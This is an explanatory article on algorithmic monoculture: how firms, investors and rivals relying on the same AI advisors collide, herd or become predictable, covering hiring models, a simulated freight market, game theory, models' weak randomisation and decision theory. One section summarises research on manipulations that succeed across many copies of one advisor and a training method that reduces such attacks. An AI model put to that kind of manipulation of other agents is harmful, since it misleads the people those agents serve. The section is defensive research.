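Economists use the price of anarchy to measure how much self-interested choices can reduce a group's total payoff. It is the total payoff from the best combination of choices divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that this ratio is at most 2 in a more general version of the hiring model, with any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) In any equilibrium, the firms' hires are therefore worth at least half of what the best choice of rankings would give them.

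The argument compares the hires in an equilibrium with the hires under the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, earlier firms may already have hired some of the candidates from the best arrangement, so the value of those candidates is part of the equilibrium total. The others would still be available, so a firm could hire someone at least as good on average by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. One of these two groups must account for at least half of the best total. If the candidates already hired do, the equilibrium total is at least half of the best total. If the available candidates do, the firms' payoffs from switching would add up to at least half of the best total. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms' actual payoffs must add up to at least as much.

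This bound requires that every ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. A biased advisor can violate this condition. If the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 for δ = 0.2 and 5 for δ = 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In an example that Kleinberg and colleagues call unrealistic, ten firms make hires worth 10 in total when hires worth about 55 were possible.

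Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the limit of 2 is nearly reached in some cases. In their example, many firms choose between two shared rankings. One always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random, while the other reliably places the two valuable candidates near the top. The firms would do nearly twice as well if they all used the second ranking, yet all using the first is an equilibrium. Everyone shares a ranking in both outcomes, so the loss comes from sharing the wrong one, and the example is not really about monoculture.

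Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. A guarantee of half the attainable value would offer little reassurance by itself. The two worked examples offer more, with losses of less than half a percent in the first and about 5% of productive hires in the second.

### Replies to the critics of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against some objections. They point out that models such as the one from 2021 assume that firms using different methods make independent errors. In practice, human recruiters share prejudices and different algorithms learn from overlapping data. Realistically, then, the alternative to one shared advisor is several advisors whose errors are correlated, so switching helps less than the models predict.

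If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms share a ranking or not, so monoculture does not shut more people out of work, as is commonly objected. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out in either case. A shared ranking does change who is left out, and whether it is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

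**Combining several models** can make one shared system better than many separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. The hires were worst when every firm used the same estimate of each candidate, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They were better when each firm had its own independent estimate, and slightly better again when all firms used the average of those estimates. Averaging 25 independent estimates, for example, reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 and gives every firm the benefit of all the information.

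Competitors may find it hard to pool separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan note that someone would have to pay for them all. A firm with good private information would also have to share it with its rivals. Existing models could supply some of the variety more cheaply, but their errors overlap. The nine models in Kohli's study were worth only about two independent votes.

Competitors can **use the same signal differently** without pooling information. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every drug company's algorithm ranked the same compound first, the companies would still have reason to pursue different ones, since only one of them could patent it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) analyses firms that all score applicants with one algorithm. If every firm pursues the top scorers, the firms compete for the same people. If some deliberately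 pursue lower scorers, firms and applicants both gain, and the gain grows in proportion to the number of firms. The price of anarchy approaches 1, so the firms can get close to the best result without a central planner.

To do this, a firm has to know how many competitors are pursuing each candidate. Baek and colleagues show that a firm generally can't work this out from its own past hiring, so the platform that supplies the scores has to reveal it. A client who follows the advisor's ranking without question is in the same position as the naive firms. Ballestero and colleagues found that language models were worse than people at choosing differently from one another.

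Hedden and Raghavan regard a lack of exploration as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each person picking the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few early failures can make them all abandon the better option, and nobody finds out the mistake. Splitting people into groups with separate records made this less likely. Similarly, two lenders with the same advisor could both stop lending to a good type of borrower after a few unlucky defaults, and neither would learn from the other's results that those loans were profitable.

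Platforms can also reduce this problem by testing options that look inferior, and even a small share of users who ignore the advice may produce enough information for the rest. In a version of the simulation where firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, firms with separate information still chose better than firms that shared an ordinary source. Firms that all started with the combined information chose better than either group.

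### A simulated freight market

In the hiring models, prices don't respond when everyone wants the same thing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market where they do. Fifty shippers, each run by a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, chose among up to 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers that received more requests than they could handle raised their prices, and those with spare capacity lowered theirs.

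On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier. In one sampled set of carriers, the GPT agents sent one carrier 34 to 38 of their 50 requests, and that carrier was also the most frequent first choice of Claude and Gemini. The average load was 16 tons and no carrier could move more than 70 tons a day, so that carrier could serve only about four or five of the shippers.

The favorite carrier combined a low price with high reliability, so the agents had not made a factual mistake in choosing it. Many people might have chosen it too, but the simulation had no human shippers for comparison. A simple program that scored every carrier by the same rule also produced strongly concentrated choices.

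The initial agreement partly broke down as the favorite's price rose. Agents tried cheap carriers that had no customer ratings yet, and these carriers then built up ratings. The remaining concentration depended partly on how many carriers each agent saw. When the list grew from 10 to 15 carriers, concentration rose steeply for two of the three companies' models but stayed flat for Claude.

Ezaki and colleagues then tested four remedies. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, a measure of their gain from trading. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models, shuffling the lists, and displaying each carrier's popularity had no clearly detectable effect. With only five to ten runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from mixing models. But the lack of a clear effect from mixing fits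 the first day's choices, when all three companies' models preferred the same carrier. The findings also agree with Baek and colleagues' theory that rivals need information about congestion.

### Models of investors who sell together

In hiring, only one firm can take each candidate, so the others must choose someone else, but thousands of investors can sell shares in the same company at once. In a 2023 speech quoted by Ballestero and colleagues, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could promote herding because investors would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator".

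The basic risk is that shared errors do not cancel out when many estimates are averaged. Suppose 100 investors each estimate a share's value with an error whose standard deviation is $10. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average error is $1. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.4, that standard deviation is about $6.40, and adding more investors hardly reduces it. When the shared error is pessimistic, many investors sell together, and the price falls without any bad news about the company.

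A further danger is that falling prices can make the pessimism come true. An April 2026 version of *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) modelled this with the formulas

r = φρβ/λ′ and multiplier = 1/(1 − r)

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, and ρ is how much noise their signals have in common. β is the fraction of any mispricing that feeds into the asset's real value, for example because a company whose shares have fallen finds it harder to borrow. λ′ is the price impact of trades. An initial fall of 1 leads to a further fall of r, then r², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r).

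If r = 0.2, for example, extreme departures from an asset's fundamental value are 1.25 times as large as they would be without AI investors. Meng and Chen's calibration gave multipliers between 1.18 and 1.54, for values of r from about 0.15 to 0.35. If β = 0, the multiplier is 1. Common noise still makes prices more volatile in that case, but a fall in price does not cause further falls.

The role of λ′ in the formula is questionable because a larger λ′ makes the multiplier smaller. Trades normally have a large price impact in thin markets, where simultaneous selling should do more damage. In November, Meng and Chen replaced the paper with a study of public filings and moved the theory to an appendix as an uncalibrated illustration. The figures of 1.18 to 1.54 therefore come from an abandoned model, and nobody has observed them in a market.

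### Experiments and market data

Laboratory tests of herding examine imitation rather than responses to common signals. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments in which investors have private information but can also see what the market is doing. Language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, although they would herd when that was profitable and they were instructed to maximise profit. This suggests that AI could reduce bubbles caused by imitation. But investors who never imitate one another can still sell at the same time if their advisors interpret the same news in the same way.

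Other simulations have produced herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes one with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and created bubbles, and another in which similar prompts led to correlated trading. Models also copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. The survey found no study that measured herding among such agents in live trading.

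Meng and Chen looked for signs of common behaviour by comparing 601 American investment funds whose advisers (here, investment firms) disclosed using AI with 1,422 whose advisers did not. The AI group's returns moved together slightly less, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The AI group's sales overlapped slightly more during the market stress of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, but those intervals all included zero too. When a second language model sorted the firms' brochures by the same rule, it often disagreed with the original labels. The filings also do not show which models the firms used, so a risk from common models could exist without appearing in these results.

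Interruptions in access to AI provide a more direct test. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026), a natural experiment, as field evidence that access to generative AI created algorithmic monoculture in the cryptocurrency market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies American shares during 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages in trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

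During outages, small investors made 6.3% fewer trades, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to trade. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17.0% at normal times. Overall volatility was 9% lower and its market-wide component 27.5% lower. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors tended to precede further price falls that later reversed. He interprets this as a collective overreaction, because sales based on good information should lower prices permanently.

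The effects on volatility are surprisingly large for a 6.3% fall in small investors' trades. There were only 21 outages, so calmer markets at those times could explain part of the difference, although the trading results held when He excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. He also had no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or which of them used it. Prices may have moved together less during outages partly because investors reacted more slowly to real news. If so, ChatGPT normally makes prices move together partly by helping people absorb the same information.

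## Games in which rivals gain by acting differently

Suppose two supermarket chains each plan to open one store, in either a large town or a small one. A chain alone in the large town earns $6 million a year, and one alone in the small town earns $4 million. If both choose the same town, competition wipes out their profit.

| | Large town | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| **Large town** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
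| **Small town** | 4, 6 | 0, 0 |

Both chains consult copies of one advisor and supply the same data. If one copy finds a reason to choose the large town, the other finds it too. If one copy then reasons that the rival will go to the large town, so the small town is better, the other does the same, and both chains end up competing in the small town. Further reasoning doesn't help, because both copies reach the same conclusion at every step.

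The advisors can give the chains different advice only if their information or dispositions differ, or by chance. For example, one chain may have private plans for a warehouse near the small town, or one advisor may be more cautious. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that agents with the same policy and observations provably miss the best payoff in such games unless they randomise. If the agents can exchange messages, each can announce a random number and the one with the higher number can choose first, but rivals rarely have such an arrangement.

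Customers may not want the chains to avoid each other. If the chains choose different towns, each town gets a store but no competition. If they choose the same town, it gets two competing stores and the other town gets none.

### The chance of a collision

If each copy recommends the large town with probability 0.7, and the two copies draw independently, both recommend it with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Both recommend the small town with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the chains collide 58% of the time. In general, if a copy recommends option *k* with probability p_k,

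P(collision) = Σ p_k²

Copies that always give the same answer send both chains to the same town. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each chain chooses the large town with a probability *p* that makes the two towns equally profitable for the other. This requires 6(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 0.6. Copies that randomise perfectly with this probability still send both chains to the same town 52% of the time. Each chain earns $2.4 million on average, less than half of the $5 million average if they always chose different towns.

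For two different advisors, the formula becomes Σ p_k q_k, where q_k is the second advisor's probability of recommending option *k*. If one favors the large town 70 to 30 and the other favors the small town 70 to 30, the chains collide 42% of the time. If both favor the large town 70 to 30, the chains collide 58% of the time, the same rate as with two copies of one advisor, so buying from a different company helps only if its model gives different answers.

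Having more options makes collisions easier to avoid. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who picks uniformly among *n* options differs from the opponent with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the opponent does, and that no other strategy guarantees more. More rivals have the opposite effect. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that if *N* agents draw from the same probabilities over *K* options, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

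(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For three chains and three towns, this is 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. For five chains and five towns it is under 4%.

In the classic El Farol bar problem, each member of a large group enjoys the bar only when it isn't crowded. If everyone uses the same forecast and it predicts a crowd, everyone stays home and the bar is empty. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews earlier research in which similar reasoning made attendance swing between too high and too low, and differences between people did more to fix this than individual sophistication. In the paper's own experiments, language models coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

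### People and models in the same experiment

Ballestero and colleagues compared 16 language models with 301 Americans in November 2025. Each participant was asked to name one item from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colors and positive numbers. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was acceptable. In the coordination treatment, participants succeeded by matching the answer of another participant of their own kind, human or AI. In the divergence treatment, they succeeded by giving a different answer from that participant. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times per treatment, in separate conversations. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models received only instructions.

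The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of a model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model adjusted to the task, but their answers were so similar to begin with that they still matched far too often when they needed to differ. A 27% chance of a match is roughly what two players would have if they chose at random from four options, and a 4% chance is what they would have with 25 options. In the divergence treatment, 50 replies from one model contained about 13 different answers on average, compared with about 30 from 50 people.

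Match rates varied widely between models. In the divergence treatment, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, while copies of Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, matched 93%. Without Gemma the average would be about 23%, so Gemma isn't responsible for the overall result. Every model did worse than people.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the task. In the divergence treatment, where they needed to give different answers, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure. But copies tend to choose the same obscure answers. When any color would do, 78% of the models' answers were blue. In the divergence treatment, they avoided blue, but 26% of their answers were teal. Purple, the most common answer among people in that treatment, made up only 12% of their answers.

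### Ways to make the answers differ

Using different models reduced matches in the divergence treatment from 27% to 8%, which is good evidence that rivals in a divergence game benefit from having different advisors. The same change reduced matches in the coordination treatment from 72% to 52%, so a firm that sometimes needs to match its rival would be at a disadvantage when it does. Pairs of models that gave similar answers in the picking treatment also tended to match more often in the divergence treatment. A firm could therefore get some idea of the risk by comparing two models' answers to ordinary questions.

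**Listing options first** also worked well. Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of the models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. When both copies of a model did this, they matched 12% of the time. Random choices from identical full lists would have matched about 2% of the time, so the models were still favoring some answers. When only one copy used a list and the other answered the divergence question as before, they matched just 4% of the time, as rarely as people do, so one firm can avoid most collisions without its rival's help.

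Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced matches in all three treatments. This helped when the models needed to differ but hurt when they needed to agree. Even at the highest setting, people were better than the models at differing.

**Assigning personas** made copies of the same model behave somewhat more like people. The researchers gave the models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. Copies with personas still matched more often than people did in the divergence treatment. For pairs of different models, personas did not reduce collisions and made coordination worse.

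Telling the models that their opponent was an identical copy lowered the match rate in the divergence treatment by only 2 percentage points, although randomising came up more often in their output. Telling them that the opponent was a person raised the match rate by 1.2 points.

Naming a color differs from most business decisions because no color is better than another. When the data favor one option, different models may all choose it, as they did in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market, where mixing three companies' models had no clear effect. The fall from 27% to 8% therefore probably overstates how much different models would help two supermarket chains that both know which town is larger.

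### Newer models and public roles

Some newer models do much better in divergence games. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their counterpart was running the same model. On their scale, the Nash equilibrium scores 0, the best joint result 1 and the worst −1. Divergence games were the hardest type. Three open models from Google scored below −0.5 on them, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, scored at least 0.86.

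Copies that drew from the same probabilities could not have scored that high, because with two options they would pick the same one at least half the time. Something must have differed between the two copies. The researchers ran one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those positions, although Sinishaw and colleagues say that the players had no label to break the tie.

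Giving two copies of a model different labels is not always enough to make them act differently. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect colored balls, and copies that reached for the same ball got nothing. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help. At temperature 0, the pair never finished the task, because the labels didn't specify which balls each copy should take. Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but when the copies had to choose different targets, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

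The copies did best when told to work out how to divide the whole task and then take the part that matched their role. This raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% across all the tests in Yuan and colleagues' environment, some of which required agents to choose the same target.

Yuan and colleagues' agents shared a goal, whereas rivals would disagree about who gets what. In the supermarket example, both advisors might conclude that the larger chain should take the large town. The smaller chain would then earn $4 million instead of $6 million, so it would prefer another rule. But it would still earn more than the $2.4 million it could expect if both chains randomised.

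### Why models randomise badly

A model could solve much of the problem by choosing at random, but current models do this poorly without outside help. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models they tested switched sharply from one answer to the other at around 50%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

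Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, link the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-tuned version was worse at sampling than its base model, and the gap grew with each stage of this training. The tuned models could still state the right probabilities when asked for them in a single reply. An advisor might therefore give a client a sensible explanation of why it should randomise, then make the same recommendation that its rival receives.

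*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found the same weakness in six newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the option with the higher requested probability, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Step-by-step reasoning made choices more predictable in the two open models that, without it, followed the instructions reasonably well or at least varied their answers. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, chose the less likely option in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in only 46 replies with reasoning.

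When shown their earlier choices, the models chose each option in the right overall proportions for a fair coin, but their choices were not random. Five of the six switched options from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could predict most of their choices from the previous one. Two copies that started with the same option and alternated would also keep making the same choice as each other.

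An outside source of random numbers largely solved the problem. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the requested and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Firms can do the same with a coin or a spreadsheet if they know which probabilities to use.

### Predicting an opponent's advice

Predictability does the most harm in a zero-sum game. An opponent with access to the same model can ask it the question the other side is likely to ask and read the answer.

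Matching pennies has the same payoffs as the penalty kick, with heads and tails in place of left and right. The matcher, like the goalkeeper, wins 1 if the choices agree, and the evader, like the striker, wins 1 if they differ. A matcher who predicts the evader's choice with probability *a* gains, on average,

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

per round. The gain is 0 for a predictor that is right half the time and 0.8 for one that is right 90% of the time. An evader who can predict the matcher gains the same amount by choosing the opposite side.

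How accurately a player can predict a rival who follows a model's advice depends on how much the advice varies and how often the player can query the model. Suppose the model recommends heads 80% of the time in matching pennies, where the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A matcher who asks once and copies the answer matches with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and gains an average of 0.36 per round. One who asks many times learns that heads is more common, always plays heads, and gains an average of 0.6.

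Foster's main experiment used a version of this game. With a base prize of $100, the matcher received $200 and the evader $100 if their choices matched, and the reverse if they didn't. In some rounds, the matcher's prize for matching on one option, called Top, rose to $400 or $800. In equilibrium, the matcher should still choose Top half the time, because the evader's prizes have not changed and the evader could exploit any other frequency. Yet with the $800 prize, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when they reasoned first. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. In many replies, the models calculated the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single option.

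Foster then measured how much an opponent could gain from this. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's best fixed response and the other half to test it. For the commercial models, the choice was based on just five replies. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model.

### Limits on prediction

**An unknown prompt** can make a prediction no better than a guess. When the prizes favored neither option, the models usually chose whichever one the prompt listed first. Google's Gemma 4 31B did so as matcher in all 1,440 replies. An opponent could predict Gemma perfectly by knowing the order, but would be right only half the time without it. The order mattered much less for most models when the prize for Top was $400 or $800, so keeping a prompt secret gives the least protection when one option is obviously attractive.

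Private data protect a party if the data can change the recommendation it receives. An opponent who doesn't know a firm's costs or stock can use the same model but can't give it the same information. If the advice would be the same for any plausible costs, however, the opponent can predict it without knowing them.

Randomness offers the strongest protection, but only if the advisor uses it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the random number tool in nearly every decision when it had access to it, and an opponent's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same was true of GPT-6 Luna. But Gemma used the tool in only 7% of decisions when the prize for Top was $400 or $800, and an opponent could still gain about 11%. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also found that even strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents to exploit them, which can leave the stronger model open to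 exploitation itself.

A client who sometimes uses their own judgement instead of following the advice is also harder to predict. If the client follows the advice with probability *f* and otherwise tosses a coin, a predictor that is right about the advice with probability *a* gains *f*(2*a* − 1) per round on average. For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the gain falls from 0.8 when the client always follows the advice to 0.4 when *f* = 0.5.

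### When both sides predict

If both players query the same model, neither can safely rely on a prediction of the other's move. Suppose the model recommends heads to everyone. The evader expects the matcher to play heads and switches to tails. The matcher, anticipating this, also switches to tails, so the evader goes back to heads, and so on. A player wins by reasoning exactly one step further than the opponent, but can lose by reasoning two steps further. The players cannot both gain from this contest, and either can avoid it by tossing a coin, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.

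Yang and Zhang gave models a business version of the game. A start-up must choose between a luxury and an affordable product, and a large competitor wants to drive it out by making the same choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the competitor matches it. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended luxury, reasoning that the competitor would expect the start-up to go for the $15 million and would block it. A competitor that had read the same reasoning could choose luxury too and leave the start-up with nothing. If the start-up chose at random, with a 60% chance of luxury, it would earn $6 million on average whatever the competitor did.

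If both sides follow advice from the same model, that advice can consistently favor one of them. In Foster's experiment with the $800 prize, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose Top in 98.9% of its replies as matcher. As evader, it predicted that the matcher would be drawn to the large prize and always chose the other option. At a base prize of $100, copies of Gemini advising both sides would earn the evader about $199, compared with $150 in equilibrium, and the matcher about $101, compared with $187.50. Switching to a different advisor would help the matcher only if that advisor didn't also choose Top, and all the other models in the experiment nearly always did.

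### Weaknesses that copies share

An outsider may also benefit when many parties use copies of one advisor, because a manipulation that works on one copy may work on the others. *The Clone Game*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), models this risk across a population of agents. In the model, each manipulation works only on agents that take a particular action. If it works on one agent, the chance that it works on another is the chance that both take the same action, called the collision probability.

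Agents can share a weakness even when every one of them seems to be doing well. If a hundred firms all gain by adopting the same standard, none of them has a reason to change and their total payoff is as high as possible. But a manipulation aimed at firms with that standard works on all of them. Testing each advisor separately for good decisions would not reveal this weakness.

The paper proposes a learning method that rewards agents for choosing rarer actions and gives each agent a private preference for some of them. Across six simple games, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61.3% to 47.2% and the collision rate from 56.9% to 43.0%, compared with a standard learning method. The agents kept 94% of their total payoff. They gave up a modest share of their payoff in every game, but how much they benefit from variety depends on how often someone attacks them.

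The link between collisions and attacks follows from the model's assumption that each weakness belongs to one action. Real advisors may share a weakness even when they recommend different actions, for example if both trust the same unreliable source. The collision rate would then understate the risk. Two advisors could also recommend the same action for different reasons, so misleading one would not mislead the other.

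### Copies that learn together

The advisors discussed so far don't learn from the collisions they cause. One might expect learning to separate them, but Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, another 2026 ICML paper, prove that it can keep them together. The supermarket example shows how this can happen. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the two chains choose the large town. The first chain's average profit is

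6p₁(1 − p₂) + 4(1 − p₁)p₂

This profit changes with p₁ at a rate of 6 − 10p₂. A learner that adjusts p₁ to increase its profit therefore raises p₁ when p₂ is below 0.6 and lowers it when p₂ is above 0.6. If the chains start with identical advisors, both make the same adjustment at every step and end up at p₁ = p₂ = 0.6, with an average profit of $2.4 million each.

Now suppose the advisors start slightly apart, with p₁ larger than p₂ by *d*. If both learn at the same speed, *d* grows at a rate of (6 − 10p₂) − (6 − 10p₁) = 10*d* until one chain always chooses the large town and the other always chooses the small one. The poor result is therefore stable only if the advisors are exactly alike.

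Karuturi and colleagues call the loss from staying alike the Price of Monoculture. They also derive a threshold for how much the advisors must differ before the rivals can stop acting alike. The supermarket example has no such threshold because any difference eventually grows, but a tiny one could take a long time to matter. The paper reports large losses in experiments with simple learning agents, with language models in a repeated game where mutual aggression is the worst outcome, and with firms choosing how much to produce.

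The proof applies most directly to learners that start identical and receive identical updates. Companies usually don't retrain a commercial advisor between clients' decisions. If two copies each learned from their own clients' results, chance would soon give them different experiences, which might lead them to choose differently. The trap is more plausible when a provider pools all its clients' results and trains one model for everyone. In the supermarket example, both chains would gain by choosing different towns, but the one in the small town would earn $4 million and the other $6 million, so each would want its rival to learn to choose the small town.

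## Reasoning about an opponent who thinks alike

Copies of one advisor collide in divergence games because they reason alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same resemblance may give each of them a reason to cooperate. Suppose two rival banks must each decide whether to warn the other about attempted fraud. Sharing its warnings costs a bank $1 million a year and saves its rival $3 million. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

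| | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Withhold** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A bank is $1 million better off if it withholds, whatever its rival does. But each bank gains $2 million if both share, and nothing if both withhold.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that two good reasoners should cooperate in such a game. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. The argument has four steps:

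1. The players face the same problem and have the same information.
2. They reason in the same way, so they will reach the same decision.
3. Either both will cooperate or both will defect.
4. Each player does better if both cooperate, so each should cooperate.

The players don't need to communicate or care about each other, since each wants only a higher payoff. The second step is the weak point, because two people or two firms rarely reason identically. Kundu and colleagues say the idea has therefore mostly been a philosophical curiosity, but that it fits AI agents much better, since two of them may use the same module to decide.

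### Evidential and causal decision theory

Even if the two banks are certain to decide alike, decision theorists disagree about the fourth step. Let q_S be the probability that the rival shares if one's own bank shares, and q_W the probability that the rival shares if one's own bank withholds. The expected payoffs are then

sharing: 3q_S − 1

withholding: 3q_W

so sharing is better if q_S − q_W is more than 1/3.

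In evidential decision theory, a player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the player takes it. The player therefore treats its own choice as evidence of what the rival will do. If the banks always decide alike, q_S = 1 and q_W = 0, so sharing has the higher expected payoff, 2 compared with 0.

In causal decision theory, a player judges an action only by what it causes. The rival cannot see the player's choice before making its own, so it shares with the same probability *p* either way. Sharing is worth 3*p* − 1 and withholding is worth 3*p*, so withholding is better by 1 for every *p*.

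The two camps can agree about the payoffs and how strongly the decisions correlate, and that neither decision affects the other. They disagree about whether q_S and q_W may differ when there is no such effect.

Causal theorists point to cases where acting on a correlation is plainly a mistake. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but nobody can prevent a storm by forcing the needle up. A bank that shares because its sharing is evidence that its rival will share too seems to be making a similar mistake. A manager who learned the rival's decision in advance would also prefer to withhold, whatever it was.

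Evidential theorists can point out that, among pairs of players who always decide alike, those who share get 2 each and those who withhold get 0. Causal theorists reply that each withholder still did as well as possible against the opponent they had.

Functional decision theory, a third position, also favors cooperating with an exact copy, because it treats the two copies' choices as logically linked results of the same computation. Kundu and colleagues think their work is unlikely to settle which theory is right, and study which one describes the models' behavior.

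### One model with two clients

Suppose the banks consult copies of one model and both copies recommend sharing. A manager can save $1 million by ignoring this advice. A causal theorist would withhold, because the rival has already received its recommendation. An evidential theorist would ask whether ignoring the advice is a sign that the rival's manager will ignore it too. That depends on how alike the two managers are. The similarity between their advisors hardly matters once both have made their recommendations.

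The copy is in a different position because it has not yet made its recommendation, so it can treat its own answer as evidence of the other copy's. But it must also consider how likely each client is to follow advice. Suppose its own client has probability *f* of following a recommendation to share, the rival has probability *f*′, and a bank that ignores the recommendation withholds. If the copy recommends sharing, its client loses *f* on average and, if the other copy makes the same recommendation, gains 3*f*′ on average. If the client always follows advice but the rival does so only a quarter of the time, the client loses 1 and gains 0.75. The copy should then advise withholding, even if it is certain that the other copy will give the same advice.

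Private facts weaken the link between the copies but do not necessarily break it. Suppose each bank has a 50% chance of a budget crisis, independently of the other, and a copy always advises a bank in crisis to withhold. When one copy's client has no crisis, the other copy will recommend sharing at most half the time. Then q_S = 0.5 and q_W = 0, so the difference is 0.5, still above the 1/3 needed for sharing to pay. If each bank had a 70% chance of a crisis, the difference would be 0.3 and sharing would no longer pay.

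Different instructions can do more damage to Hofstadter's argument. If one bank asks its advisor for the best long-term result and the other asks how to beat its rival, the copies are no longer solving the same problem, and the argument's first step fails. Identical instructions may not help if the models differ. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) reports that models from different families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction about being rational.

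Causal and evidential decision theory agree about the choice if the developer makes it, because a company that trains a model to recommend sharing causes both copies to recommend it. Shaki and colleagues avoid the dispute between the theories by treating each provider as a single player that chooses the instructions for all its clients.

### The similarity equilibrium

Real advisors are rarely exact copies, so Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for players who are alike to some degree. The similarity score *b* is the probability, as a player sees it, that the opponent would make the same change of strategy. In a two-player game in which both players have the same options and payoffs, let both use strategy *s*. This is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s*′,

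u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s)

The left side is a player's payoff if both keep to *s*. The right side is the payoff from switching to *s*′ when the opponent also switches with probability *b* and otherwise keeps to *s*. If *b* = 0, this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium. If *b* = 1, *s* must be the strategy with the highest payoff when both players use it.

In the banks' game, both get 2 if both share. If one bank considers withholding, its rival also withholds with probability *b*, which gives the bank 0, and continues to share with probability 1 − *b*, which gives it 3. Mutual sharing is therefore an equilibrium if

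2 ≥ 3(1 − b), or b ≥ 1/3

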